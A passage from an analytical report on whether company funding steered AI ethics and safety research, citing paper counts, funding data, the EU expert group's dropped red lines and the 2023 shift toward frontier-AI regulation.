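| Went beyond a cursory mention of law | More than half | One in three | One in five |

Companies covered fewer topics, but their documents were much shorter. The scoring allowed for length to some extent, since a single clear sentence in a one-page code could earn a 2, but a 14-page document still has less room to mention 25 topics than a longer one. Once Schiff and colleagues excluded absent topics, all three groups averaged between 1.5 and 1.63, so companies treated the topics they did raise about as fully as the others did.

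Companies gave relatively high priority to bias, transparency, consent and deception. Schiff and colleagues point out that a developer can claim to solve several of these with technical fixes. NGOs focused more than companies on accountability, misuse and misinformation, and governments focused more on jobs and economic growth. This pattern fits Ochigame's argument that firms prefer problems they can solve by adjusting a product. The difference between companies and NGOs on law also fits this argument, but it rests on few documents. Only about five of the 26 company documents covered law, and four more would have brought companies level with NGOs.

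One of the 25 topics was "artificial general intelligence and existential threats"; few studies count anything this close to catastrophic risk. The topic was among the six least covered. Most documents that raised it described the danger as uncertain or unrealistic and argued against making it a priority. Companies wrote only 23% of the documents, so even if they had never mentioned the topic, that would have lowered the overall average by less than a quarter. Governments and NGOs must have largely neglected it too.

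The study classifies documents by author rather than funder. An NGO that depended on company donations would still count as an NGO, so the comparison would understate differences between company-funded work and other work. A company's published principles are also written largely for customers and may not reflect the research it paid for.

### Company and university papers on generative AI

Two later studies of research papers seem to contradict each other. *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (Ahmed, Das and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than six million articles and found that most AI firms published little or nothing on responsible AI, meaning research on AI's ethical, social and legal sides. Leading firms published far less of it than leading universities, and on a narrower range of topics. But *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, by Ilan Strauss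 and three co-authors, found that "safety and reliability" made up 16% of company papers on generative AI and 12% of university papers.

Much of the contradiction comes from differing definitions. Strauss and colleagues included technical work on testing models and making them behave as intended in "safety and reliability research", and companies do a lot of that work. A paper on teaching a chatbot to follow instructions would fit this category but would rarely count as a study of AI's social or legal effects.

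Strauss and colleagues started from generative AI papers published between January 2020 and March 2025 by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. They used keywords and an OpenAI model to select 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, then used a model to sort them into eight classes. Most of their counts divide credit for a paper among its authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half an OpenAI paper.

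They found that companies were increasingly focusing on alignment (making a model act in line with human values and intentions) and on testing models, mostly before release. Companies had become less interested in bias, leaving universities to do most of that research. Throughout the period, companies had given low priority to policy and governance and to the effects of products already in use.

In the later years, companies neglected research on bias, the subject they were supposed to find useful and safe. This runs against the claim that they steered research towards deployment topics and away from catastrophe. Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and a philosophy of existential risk, which treats the model itself as the source of danger. Critics who think companies encourage talk of catastrophe can cite this in support.

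The study gives much less detail about the years before 2023, and shows its yearly breakdown only in a chart, without figures. Strauss and colleagues describe OpenAI's early work, including the GPT-2 release study, as research on deployment, and say the company later turned towards existential risks and profitable applications. OpenAI, at least, seems to have started by studying the subjects that companies are now accused of neglecting.

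### How large the gap on deployment is

Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words related to eight areas of high-risk use, and found them in 6% of university papers and 4% of company papers.

| Area | University papers | Company papers | Per 1,000 university papers | Per 1,000 company papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 14.8 | 5.9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 14.8 | 5.2 |
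| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10.1 | 5.9 |
| Accuracy, including false answers | 28 | 24 | 7.8 | 15.7 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 | 6 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

Companies gave much less attention than universities to medicine, misinformation and finance, about the same to disclosure, and more to accuracy, which their customers notice. The medical gap may have little to do with companies steering research. The search terms included "hospital" and "clinician", and universities with medical schools write about hospitals regardless of who funds them. Many of the papers were not about risk, since only 26% of those on medicine and 18% of those on finance counted as safety research. Misinformation is better evidence of neglect by companies, because universities wrote about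 it nearly three times as often relative to their output and have no comparable institutional reason to do so.

The sample is also limited to papers that mention terms such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer". This excludes most work on facial recognition, court risk scores and hiring software, which were the subjects of much of the governance research that companies funded before 2023. Google DeepMind wrote 63% of the company papers, so the company results largely reflect Google's research.

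Company citation counts are probably too low, because the data omit an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000 citations. Adding it would raise OpenAI's total from 17,709 to almost 31,000 and widen the companies' lead in alignment.

Published papers are an incomplete record of research. Strauss and colleagues found signs that public output fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may have been withholding papers for competitive reasons. Companies can also withhold findings for other reasons, as Google's review of sensitive topics shows.

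Two of the study's three funders, the Sloan Foundation and the Omidyar Network, belong to a group of philanthropies with a record of supporting work on present-day technology. The study's conclusion, that researchers need more access to systems in use, suits that agenda. This is no reason to doubt the counts, but Omidyar's grants should get the same scrutiny as Google's.

### What "alignment" and "safety" include

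Few studies code catastrophic risk separately, and Strauss and colleagues do not. Their alignment category includes work on making models "functional, helpful, and harmless" as well as work on deception and power-seeking. Suppose a company publishes 100 safety papers in 2020 and another 100 in 2024. Its alignment papers rise from 20 to 60, but only 10 of them each year are about losing control of advanced systems. Alignment research has tripled while research on catastrophic risk has not grown, and the 40 additional papers might all be about making the company's chatbot more helpful.

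Coders could also give each paper only one label, so they would have to choose between deployment and catastrophic risk for work on publication rules, which belongs under both.

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney and Guest (2024) found 80 relevant safety papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024 and sorted them into nine approaches. They thought companies might continue to neglect three approaches: deliberately training models to misbehave so that researchers can study the result, handling risks from AI systems that interact, and building systems that are safe by design, for example with formal proofs.

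This suggests that commercial incentives could affect which methods are studied within research on catastrophic risk. A company may fund safety work generously but prefer methods that improve the models it already sells over, for example, work on proving that a system will behave in a certain way, which might require a different kind of system. However, Delaney and Guest did not cover universities, so their count cannot show how much company priorities differ from anyone else's. They also did not count ethics research.

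A laboratory's public language can give a different impression of its priorities. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) analysed OpenAI's public documents and found that the language of safety and risk dominated, while that of academic and activist ethics was missing. They discuss this as possible ethics washing. If they are right, a company can use the language of safety for the same purpose that Metzinger thought the language of ethics served. But counting words can miss ethical concerns, because OpenAI may discuss discrimination under the heading of safety, as it did when it studied bias in GPT-2.

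Researchers have begun to use better categories. *Whose Safety?* (2026) sorts 69,290 papers, including work from FAccT and the main language-processing conferences, and separates "AI Ethics & Fairness" from "Frontier & Misalignment". Some work still fits both categories, such as research on explaining a system's decisions or making it robust.

*Whose Safety?* deliberately defines frontier safety more narrowly than the *International AI Safety Report* does, using the risks that trigger action under companies' own safety frameworks. This is sensible for a study of what companies act on. But if other researchers adopt this definition, companies will have influenced how the field measures its priorities, even without funding that work.

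### Papers that thank a company for money

Most studies identify company research by where the authors work. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, used funding instead. They studied 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022, using a database that extracts funders' names mainly from acknowledgements. They counted any funder that was neither public nor non-profit as industry, a much broader category than the "Big Tech" in their title.

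Industry-funded AI papers at these conferences rose from 4% of the total in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, companies funded about 10% of papers, public or non-profit bodies funded 51%, and the other 39% named no funder.

| Funding named in the paper | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations | Papers with high citation impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 4,801 | 86 | 304 | 12% |
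| Public or non-profit | 25,190 | 44 | 171 | 4% |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 49 | 2% |

Industry-funded papers attracted much more attention, which matters for their effect on agendas because later researchers build on the papers they read. Strauss and colleagues found a similar advantage for authors employed by companies, even after allowing for differences in topic. But the funding may not have caused the attention. Companies may fund researchers who are already well known, and they release software and datasets that users must cite.

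Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 between type of funding and citations, and take this to mean that funding accounts for 13.3% of the variation. The share of variation explained is normally the square of the correlation, which here is about 1.8%. Type of funding therefore predicts an individual paper's citations poorly, despite the large differences between the group averages.

Their evidence that company-funded research is insular is also weaker than their title suggests. Industry-funded papers cited one another more than other papers cited them, but publicly funded papers and unfunded papers each showed a stronger tendency to cite their own group. The claim that company-funded research neglects older work rests on a small difference. The papers it cited were on average 4.79 years old, compared with 5.03 years for those cited by unfunded papers.

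In industry-funded papers, 77% of citations went to the ten fields they cited most, compared with 75% for papers with public or non-profit funding and 72% for papers with no funding. Industry-funded papers leaned towards linguistics and fields that need a lot of data and computing power, while publicly funded papers leaned more towards theory. These are differences between branches of computer science, so they provide little evidence about whether company money favoured research on fairness over research on catastrophic risks. The ten conferences also did not include FAccT, which covers fairness, accountability and transparency.

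### Who pays and who employs

Counting authors' employers and counting the funders they thank can both easily produce errors, as the papers already described in connection with Google, DeepMind and Oxford show.

| Kind of paper | Counted by employer | Counted by acknowledgement | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google staff write a paper and thank no funder | Company | No funding | Company |
| Oxford researchers thank DeepMind for a grant | University | Company | Company, at least in part |
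| Oxford researchers with DeepMind money do not mention it | University | No funding, or another funder | Company, at least in part |
| A professor with an earlier Google award uses a public grant | University | Public | Public, with a past company tie |

Classifying papers by their authors' employers makes university research look more independent of companies than it is. Abdalla and Abdalla found that more than half of the AI professors whose funding they could trace had received company awards. Their sample included MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, three of the six universities that Strauss and colleagues used. If company money changed what those professors studied, the gap between company and university papers will understate its effect.

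Counting acknowledgements, by contrast, probably misses much in-house research, because employees have little reason to thank their employer for a grant. Their papers would be counted as having no funding, even though in-house research is most likely where companies spent the most on AI governance.

Counting every past financial tie identifies more funding but is weaker evidence of influence, and such figures become exaggerated as other writers repeat them. Abdalla and Abdalla found that ten of 17 opinion pieces in the general science journals *Nature* and *Science* had such ties, but Gnewuch and Ruas cite the result as 59% of papers on ethics and society in top AI journals.

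### Researchers who already held the view

A difference in topics may also come from hiring. If a company recruits people who already study language models, its researchers will write more about language models than a philosophy department does, even if none of them change their interests after joining. In interviews for *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016), many people in the field said the kind of research they did had not fundamentally changed when they moved from a university to a company. Their accounts concern machine learning in general, and people may not notice gradual changes in their own work. But the accounts fit the careers of Brundage and Dafoe, who both had established interests before they joined companies and kept them afterward.

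One industry researcher quoted in *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* thought academics should work on "the things that business isn't interested in". If academics take that advice, they and companies will study increasingly different topics, even if company money changes nobody's opinions. Universities may now do most of the research on bias partly because companies do so much on alignment.

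Ethics and safety researchers also come from separate traditions. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes one community concerned with robustness, alignment and existential risk, and another with fairness, accountability and immediate social effects. It supports this with an analysis of research networks. A laboratory that hires its first few safety researchers from one community will probably find the next few through those hires. A handful of early appointments could therefore concentrate its research heavily on one set of topics.

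Staff can also influence their employer. Ahmed and Jia (2024), in *Human Capital's Role in Corporate Adoption of Socially Responsible Practices*, collected the responsible-AI principles of more than 8,700 firms and compared them with the firms' job adverts, publications and patents. They argue that AI scientists care about responsible practice and that firms adopt principles to attract them. A company whose scientists worry about bias may then fund research on bias to keep them. A table of research topics would look the same if the company had steered its researchers instead.

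Companies' choices about which researchers to fund affect the field even when no researcher changes direction, because the researchers they fund can train more students and publish more. It would be wrong to describe this as researchers abandoning their views for money.

### What funders without a product chose

Research funded by foundations and public agencies is the most useful comparison because these funders had no products to sell. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) describes the usual worry that industry money favours applied topics and short-term benefits over basic research with distant results. If that explains why so much early AI ethics research dealt with bias and transparency, research funded by foundations and public agencies should show a different focus.

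Many funders other than companies did not prioritise catastrophic risk. The Ethics and Governance of AI Fund, which was not company money, spent almost nothing on it. The US National Science Foundation had identified fairness as a priority before Amazon joined its programme, and the foundations that earmarked grants to the Partnership on AI (PAI) chose journalism and workers' rights. Catastrophic risk appeared in between one in eight and about three in ten of PAI's listed outputs, depending on the classification, a larger share than the Fund's record would suggest. Compared with these funders, companies show no sign of having reduced attention to the subject.

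How much company-funded research differed from other research depends largely on the comparison group. It looks very different when compared with research funded by Open Philanthropy, which entered the field largely out of concern about advanced AI. Disclosed independent grants up to 2022 totaled $122 million to $138 million. About $33 million of that, from the Fund and the National Science Foundation, went to deployment topics. Another $31 million to $47 million went to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, GovAI, OpenAI and Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre, which worked largely on advanced AI.

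The remaining $58 million went to CSET, the national security think tank at Georgetown. Catastrophic-risk research received roughly three-quarters of the independent money if CSET is included, and between a quarter and a third if it isn't. How far company funding differed from independent funding therefore depends on how CSET is classified.

A fairer comparison would match similar funders and recipients. DeepMind and the Fund chose similar subjects and funded three of the same institutions. It is therefore hard to argue that DeepMind steered those institutions towards deployment topics, since the Fund, which had no products to sell, was also paying them for such work.

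The comparison group was not fully independent of industry, since the Fund had personal ties to Microsoft and Google. Microsoft scientists had also helped start the fairness literature before most of these programmes existed. If companies made fairness prominent, foundations may have taken up the subject partly for that reason. A comparison of grants made after 2016 would not capture that influence.

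A coder would file both the Fund's work and Amazon's programme under bias and fairness, but the Fund supported campaigns against facial surveillance, while Amazon's programme required computational methods. This contrast and the small difference over law that Schiff and colleagues found suggest that company money affected the remedies researchers considered more than it affected whether they studied present or future harms. None of the large paper counts include the papers' recommendations.

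### Data that would separate the explanations

Researchers could largely settle whether company money changed what people studied by following individuals instead of counting papers. They would need a list of AI governance researchers, the date each first took company money, and the topics of their papers before and after. They would also need a similar group who applied for the money and narrowly missed getting it, because people's interests change over time even without company money.

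Suppose the share of papers dealing with fairness rose from 20% to 35% among funded researchers after their grants, and from 20% to 30% among unsuccessful applicants over the same years. The field as a whole was probably moving towards fairness, and the grants added only about 5 of the 15 percentage points.

| Explanation | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| Companies changed researchers' topics | Funded researchers shift after the grant, and narrowly rejected applicants shift less |
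| Companies picked people who already agreed | Funded researchers worked on the same topics before the grant and do not shift |
| Companies and universities divided the labour | Academics leave a topic after companies enter it, including academics who never sought company money |
| Staff influenced their employers | A company's topics change after it hires people who already work on them |

Researchers could start with the National Science Foundation, which kept the reviewers' ratings for its programme with Amazon. Comparing proposals rated just above and just below the funding cutoff would show how a grant affected what applicants went on to study. Separating Amazon's influence from the foundation's would require a second comparison, with a similar programme that had no company partner.

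Some of the data needed to compare company-funded research with other research is already public. *AI Ethics Global Document Collection*, by Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues, contains the data behind their study, so others could check who funded each NGO and reclassify the documents. Gnewuch and Ruas have published their list of funders, which researchers could match to papers from FAccT and similar conferences. Coders would then have to record catastrophic risk as its own category, allow more than one topic per paper, and note whether each paper proposed a technical fix, a legal duty or a ban.

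Public records would still omit the projects that companies turned down and the drafts they changed. A company could disclose these without revealing trade secrets by giving an outside auditor its grant applications and its log of publication reviews. The auditor could check whether the company rejected proposals critical of its products more often than others with similar ratings.

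## How the research reached governments and what they took up

Research on AI reached governments through expert groups, replies to public consultations, citations in official documents and researchers who took government jobs. Companies paid some of the people involved in each of these. They also lobbied directly, so a law that suits an AI company may be the result of its lobbying rather than the research it funded.

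### The European Commission's expert group

In 2018 the European Commission, which proposes the EU's laws, appointed 52 people to a High-Level Expert Group on AI. It asked them to write ethics guidelines and then to recommend policies and investments. The group published a draft of the guidelines in December 2018 and the final version in April 2019.

Thomas Metzinger, the philosopher who accused companies of ethics washing, was a member. In his slides for a European Parliament event in March 2019, he called the guidelines "strongly industry-dominated" (Metzinger, 2019). *No red lines*, by Klöver and Fanta, reports that he thought politicians, as well as companies, staged debates about ethics as a substitute for regulation.

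Businesses supplied about half the members. Klöver and Fanta counted 23 people from companies such as Google, IBM, Nokia and Airbus, or 26 including lobby groups, but only four ethics specialists. The software company SAP had three links to the group: its own AI specialist, its lobby group DigitalEurope, and the chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, who sat on SAP's supervisory board. EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) counted 56 members in total, including 26 from business, 21 academics and six civil society organisations. Internal documents showed that the Commission had first planned for fewer corporate members and more from civil society.

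At least nine of the academics and civil society members belonged to institutions funded by large technology companies. Adding them to the 26 gives 35 of 56, or 63%, but these ties did not reliably predict what members argued. When Google's representative proposed copying part of Google's own ethics guidelines into the EU text, the group refused. Sabine Köszegi, who explained to EUobserver why members were angry, taught at the Technical University of Vienna, which had company funding. Access Now also took money from technology companies but pushed for outright bans.

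Company-funded work did enter the guidelines through the academics. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) took its five principles (do good, do no harm, preserve human agency, be fair, operate transparently) from a project called AI4People. Luciano Floridi, an Oxford philosopher and member of the group, was the lead author of the project's paper. His co-authors included Christoph Lütge, who would soon run Facebook's institute in Munich. The paper compared six earlier sets of principles, including the Tenets of the Partnership on AI (PAI) and the Asilomar principles of the Future of Life Institute, which focuses mainly on catastrophic risk.

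PAI was thus one of six sources for a list that nearly everyone could accept. The serious disagreement was over what to forbid.

### How the red lines disappeared

The group asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to draw up "red lines", meaning things nobody in Europe should do with AI. After several workshops, their list included researching autonomous weapons, scoring citizens as China does, automatically identifying people by their faces, and concealing that a system is AI.

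A leaked early draft contained a section on red lines, according to Freshfields' *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*. When the group published its draft in December, the section had become "critical concerns", with a note that members disagreed about how concerning the items were. Metzinger told EUobserver that Ala-Pietilä had instructed him to remove any mention of "non-negotiable" uses, and that industry representatives had threatened to leave if the word stayed.

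Other evidence fits this account, which comes from someone who lost the argument. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *Tech Companies Shaping the Rules Governing AI*, which reprints a WIRED article, reports that Microsoft praised the draft for listing "concerns" instead of "red lines". DigitalEurope represented Microsoft in the group, and Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC said that DigitalEurope's head, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, had worked to get the term "red lines" removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment on Pachl's claim to Klöver and Fanta.

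The public consultation began after the red lines had been removed, so it cannot explain the change. The European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018) records more than 500 comments by February 2019, all on a text that companies had already helped to soften.

However, the company representatives were employees and lobbyists, and they seem to have got the red lines removed by threatening to leave, without needing funded academics to argue that bans were unnecessary. The removal is good evidence of corporate influence but weak evidence that research funding produced it.

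### Long-term risk in the guidelines

The December draft also had a short section on longer-term concerns, which the group called "highly controversial". It listed artificial consciousness, machines that make their own moral judgements, and general AI that improves itself without supervision. In a footnote, the group explained that a system which builds more powerful successors might lose its alignment with human values even if its designers were careful. The group thought such outcomes unlikely but potentially very harmful, and suggested spending money to reduce the uncertainty.

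Only a footnote on long-term risks remained in the final version of the European Commission's AI ethics guidelines. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who had helped Metzinger draft text for the guidelines, quoted an article in which Metzinger wrote that the substance on these risks had been "destroyed" (*The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, 2019).

According to Klöver and Fanta, two academics forced this change. Floridi and the ethicist Virginia Dignum threatened to withdraw if the passage stayed. Google and Microsoft funded Floridi's laboratory at Oxford, so a critic could still suspect that company money influenced him. But Floridi had dismissed fears of superintelligent machines in print by 2016, and many scholars without company grants agreed with him. Google may have funded him because he already held those views.

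The bans were therefore dropped from the document largely because of companies, but most of its discussion of catastrophic risk was cut because of academics who thought the subject unrealistic.

### What other members answered, and what became law

Bonefeld-Dahl called the group diverse and its work balanced. Floridi said that funders had not influenced any of his research or advice. Andrea Renda, who held a Google-funded chair at the College of Europe while serving on the group, said Google had played no part in choosing him and had never interfered. The Commission would not release the experts' declarations of independence because, it said, they contained personal data. Lütge, defending his own institute rather than the group, told Times Higher Education that a company's motives matter less than the results.

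Metzinger called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of but "the best in the world on the subject", as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* records. In an interview with Forschung & Lehre (2021), he still supported the basic European idea of competing with America and China by selling technology that people can trust.

Metzinger charged that ethics debates delay binding rules. The group had to suspend its work on legal recommendations in November 2018 because it feared missing the deadline for the guidelines. This delayed them by about five months, at a time when DigitalEurope saw little need for stricter laws. The Commission nevertheless proposed the AI Act in April 2021, two years after the guidelines, and used five of the group's seven requirements in it. By the time the EU adopted the Act in 2024, much of Metzinger's list had returned.

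| Use on the list of red lines | Group's draft, December 2018 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring citizens | A danger to freedom; people should ideally be able to opt out | Banned where it leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment |
| Identifying people by their faces | Use should be proportionate | Police may use live systems in public only for listed purposes |
| AI that hides what it is | Developers should make sure people know | Developers must make sure people know |
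| Autonomous weapons | Support for the European Parliament's call for a binding position | Outside the Act, which excludes military uses |

So the ethics debate did not prevent binding law, and removing the red lines from an advisory text did not settle what the law would forbid. Companies got more of what they wanted on enforcement. *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, describes how large technology firms pressed for developers to assess their own high-risk systems. Most developers of such systems do this under the Act.

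The ethicists had less influence than their critics or sponsors might have expected. When the Commission published its White Paper on AI in February 2020, Metzinger and Coeckelbergh complained in *Und was ist mit der Ethik?* that the Commission had not listened to its own experts, and asked whether it had used the group's ethicists as a fig leaf.

### Testing the argument that "ethical AI" served to avoid regulation

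In December 2019, Rodrigo Ochigame made a broader version of Metzinger's charge in an essay for The Intercept. The essay begins with the scandals of 2018, including Facebook's loss of private data to a political marketing firm, Google's work for the Pentagon and Amazon's sale of facial recognition to the police. Workers and campaigners demanded legal limits. Ochigame argued that companies responded with ethical principles and tools for detecting bias, and funded academics whose research made such measures look adequate. Scholars such as Wagner, in *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*, also made this broader charge.

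Companies may have seen the criticism coming, but they were not simply reacting to the headlines of 2018. Microsoft published its principles in January of that year, two months before the first scandal on his list, and DeepMind's ethics unit and PAI are older still.

Ochigame's account of what companies wanted from legislators is better supported. In February 2019 Microsoft backed a privacy bill in the Washington state senate that required sellers of facial recognition to let outsiders test it for accuracy and bias. It opposed a stricter bill that would have suspended government use. By April it also opposed the lower house's version of the privacy bill, which required independent proof, before any sale, that the software worked equally well for all skin tones and both sexes. A Microsoft lobbyist said this "would effectively ban facial recognition technology". The legislation failed. Microsoft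 had supported testing as long as the test could not keep its product off the market, which is broadly consistent with Ochigame's account.

The episode fits poorly with the other half of his argument, about research. The demand for equal accuracy across skin tones and sexes came directly from research on algorithmic fairness, which he describes as useful to companies. Legislators had turned that demand into a condition that Microsoft said it could not meet. In the same year, San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville, Massachusetts, banned city agencies from using facial recognition, so the growth of company-funded ethics research did not prevent such bans.

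Ochigame's best evidence about research and legislation concerns PAI. In November 2018, PAI's staff asked academic members to contribute to a statement for California's Judicial Council on S.B. 10, a law that would replace cash bail with software that scores the risk of releasing each defendant. Ochigame and three colleagues at the MIT Media Lab opposed any use of such software. One of them warned that PAI's draft would "validate" such tools by treating bias as a technical problem that better data could solve. Joichi Ito, the lab's director, complained to a billionaire investor that PAI would "water down stuff we try to say".

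PAI's final version listed minimum requirements for using the software. In a modest concession, it added that many experts thought nobody should be detained on a score alone, without an individual hearing. The statement probably mattered little, because California's voters rejected S.B. 10 in a referendum in November 2020. No large PAI member sold the software, so profit cannot easily explain why PAI preferred requirements to a ban.

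Company research also reached the US military. In November 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, recommended ethical principles for the Pentagon's use of AI. The board cited ethics research groups at Google, Microsoft and IBM, along with academics whom the MIT-Harvard fund had supported. This is one of the clearest cases of company research in an official text, though the board's members included executives from Google and Microsoft. The board also adapted what it borrowed, avoiding the word "fairness" because the Pentagon seeks an unfair advantage in combat.

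Other people with indirect company backing worked for binding rules. Mutale Nkonde took part in discussions while members of Congress drafted the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019. Nkonde was a fellow at Data & Society, an institute that a Microsoft grant had helped to start. The bill, which did not pass, would have required companies to check their systems for bias and other harm to consumers. Ochigame would class this as moderate regulation that companies can accept, but Google had argued in January 2019 that existing rules and self-regulation would be enough "in the vast majority of instances".

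Overall, Ochigame describes the companies' lobbying accurately. His claim that the research they funded made the lobbying work is less convincing, since legislators who wanted strict rules also used that research.

### Official citations of the Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI's (PAI) claims of influence mostly concern ABOUT ML, its project on documenting machine learning systems. On its anniversary timeline, PAI reports that the White House cited ABOUT ML in its AI Bill of Rights in 2022. It also reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Departments of Labor and State, and two other agencies cited its policy work in 2024. It does not explain what any of them took from the work. The AI Bill of Rights was a set of non-binding recommendations, so even a prominent citation in it would not have changed what companies had to do.

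PAI's timeline says that the "National Security Council" cited ABOUT ML in 2020 in recommendations to Congress. That council advises the president, so PAI almost certainly means the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body that Congress had created to advise on AI. Schmidt also chaired this commission. Its members included Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who had chaired PAI's board, and Jason Matheny of CSET, the Georgetown think tank that Open Philanthropy funded. A citation from a commission that included PAI's former chair is weaker evidence of independent interest than PAI's wording suggests.

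What the Partnership on AI (PAI) submitted to NIST is better documented. In August 2021, PAI responded to NIST's request for ideas about a framework for managing AI risk (Partnership on AI, 2021). It recommended its paper on publication norms, ABOUT ML, and its AI Incident Database, which it discussed at greatest length. CSET had developed the method for classifying incidents in the database, so an independent funder had paid for part of what PAI was offering.

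NIST had already decided that its framework would be "voluntary, and non-prescriptive", a phrase PAI quoted from the request. PAI supplied tools that suited this approach but did not persuade NIST to choose it. Proposals from a campaign group asking for bans would not have fit the request.

### Evidence in consultation replies

Replies like PAI's are public, so researchers can examine them in bulk. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. They used language models to extract every source the commenters cited, and checked samples by hand.

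In comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence of all kinds, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and more law. If companies were using consultations to bury officials in technical material, their comments should have contained more citations than other people's. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that comments alone let companies capture regulators through information.

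Their method could miss subtler influence. They classify commenters by organisation, so a university's citation of a company-funded paper counts as evidence from a university. The method could also miss companies that get their way by meeting officials in private, since they have little need to cite research. Supplying evidence also doesn't necessarily change a rule. Tran and colleagues cite earlier research in which well-resourced businesses had more effect on final rules than other commenters did. They also cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

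### The turn of 2023

Before 2023, governments rarely considered legislating on catastrophic risk from AI. By spring 2023, after ChatGPT's release, ministers were asking what more capable successors might do. In May, Sam Altman of OpenAI told the US Senate that the government should license the most powerful models. Later that month, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

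*Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper published that July, turned this concern into proposals. Its lead author, Markus Anderljung, worked at GovAI, which refused company donations, but the paper's 24 authors also included Miles Brundage and others at OpenAI, staff of Google DeepMind, and Horvitz of Microsoft. They argued that "frontier" models are hard to regulate because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse after release, and models spread quickly once somebody copies or leaks them. They proposed safety standards, a duty to register and report to government, and powers to enforce the standards, possibly by licensing developers. The standards would include assessing risks before release and letting outsiders test the model.

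AI lab staff had been writing about several of these ideas since 2018, and independent funders had paid for much of the academic work on them. The paper therefore drew on research funded by both the labs and independent funders.

Also in July, four leading companies founded the Frontier Model Forum to develop common safety practices and share what they learned with governments. In November the British government held its summit at Bletchley Park, where the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

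Some of the researchers then joined governments. Jade Leung, who had helped build GovAI and co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation* while at OpenAI, became chief technology officer of Britain's new AI Safety Institute. Matheny had gone from CSET to the White House in 2021. Companies and independent funders had both paid to train people whom governments needed once they took up the subject.

### Did companies promote talk of catastrophe to shape the rules?

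Critics have made two distinct accusations. One is that leading companies wanted strict rules, such as licences, that small rivals could not afford. Economists have described this kind of "regulatory capture" since the 1970s. The other, made by Nicolas Kayser-Bril, is that companies talked about distant catastrophe to avoid rules on present harm. A company with this second aim would lobby against most of the strict laws that the first accusation says companies wanted.

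A $10 million licence would add 1% to the cost of a $1 billion training run, but use up half the budget of a start-up with $20 million. Whether the licence protects the big company depends on whom the law covers. If it applies only to models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, the start-up would not have to pay.

The companies' lobbying in Europe is hard to reconcile with a wish for strict rules. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023) describes their campaign that year against regulating foundation models under the Act. When the EU later drafted a code of practice for such models, Meta called it "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper, according to the same group's *Coded for Privileged Access*. Meta had never been among the companies warning of extinction, but OpenAI and Google had also resisted parts of the Act.

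Defenders of regulation add that accusations of capture can be a lobbying tactic. *Reverse regulatory capture* describes industry interests that complain of capture to defeat a rule. Several of the loudest complaints in 2023 came from the investor Marc Andreessen and Yann LeCun of Meta, who both had commercial reasons to oppose limits on AI.

This evidence does less to weaken the charge that warnings of extinction distracted from present harms, because a company could issue such warnings in public and still resist every actual law. But the effects of any distraction are harder to find. The AI Act kept its rules on hiring, credit and policing, and added duties for general-purpose models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with both discrimination and dangerous models. Attention may have shifted in ways that laws do not record, but legislators and officials did not drop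 present harms in either case to address catastrophic risks.

### What policy experts saw

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues tested these suspicions in January and February 2024 through 17 interviews with people close to the process: congressional staff, academics, and experts at think tanks and advocacy groups. Most interviewees were American, and none worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. The researchers showed each of them a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

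| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | Arguing that regulation would help China win an "AI arms race" |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding laboratories and research centres |
| Managing information | 9 | Publishing less about GPT-4 than about earlier models |
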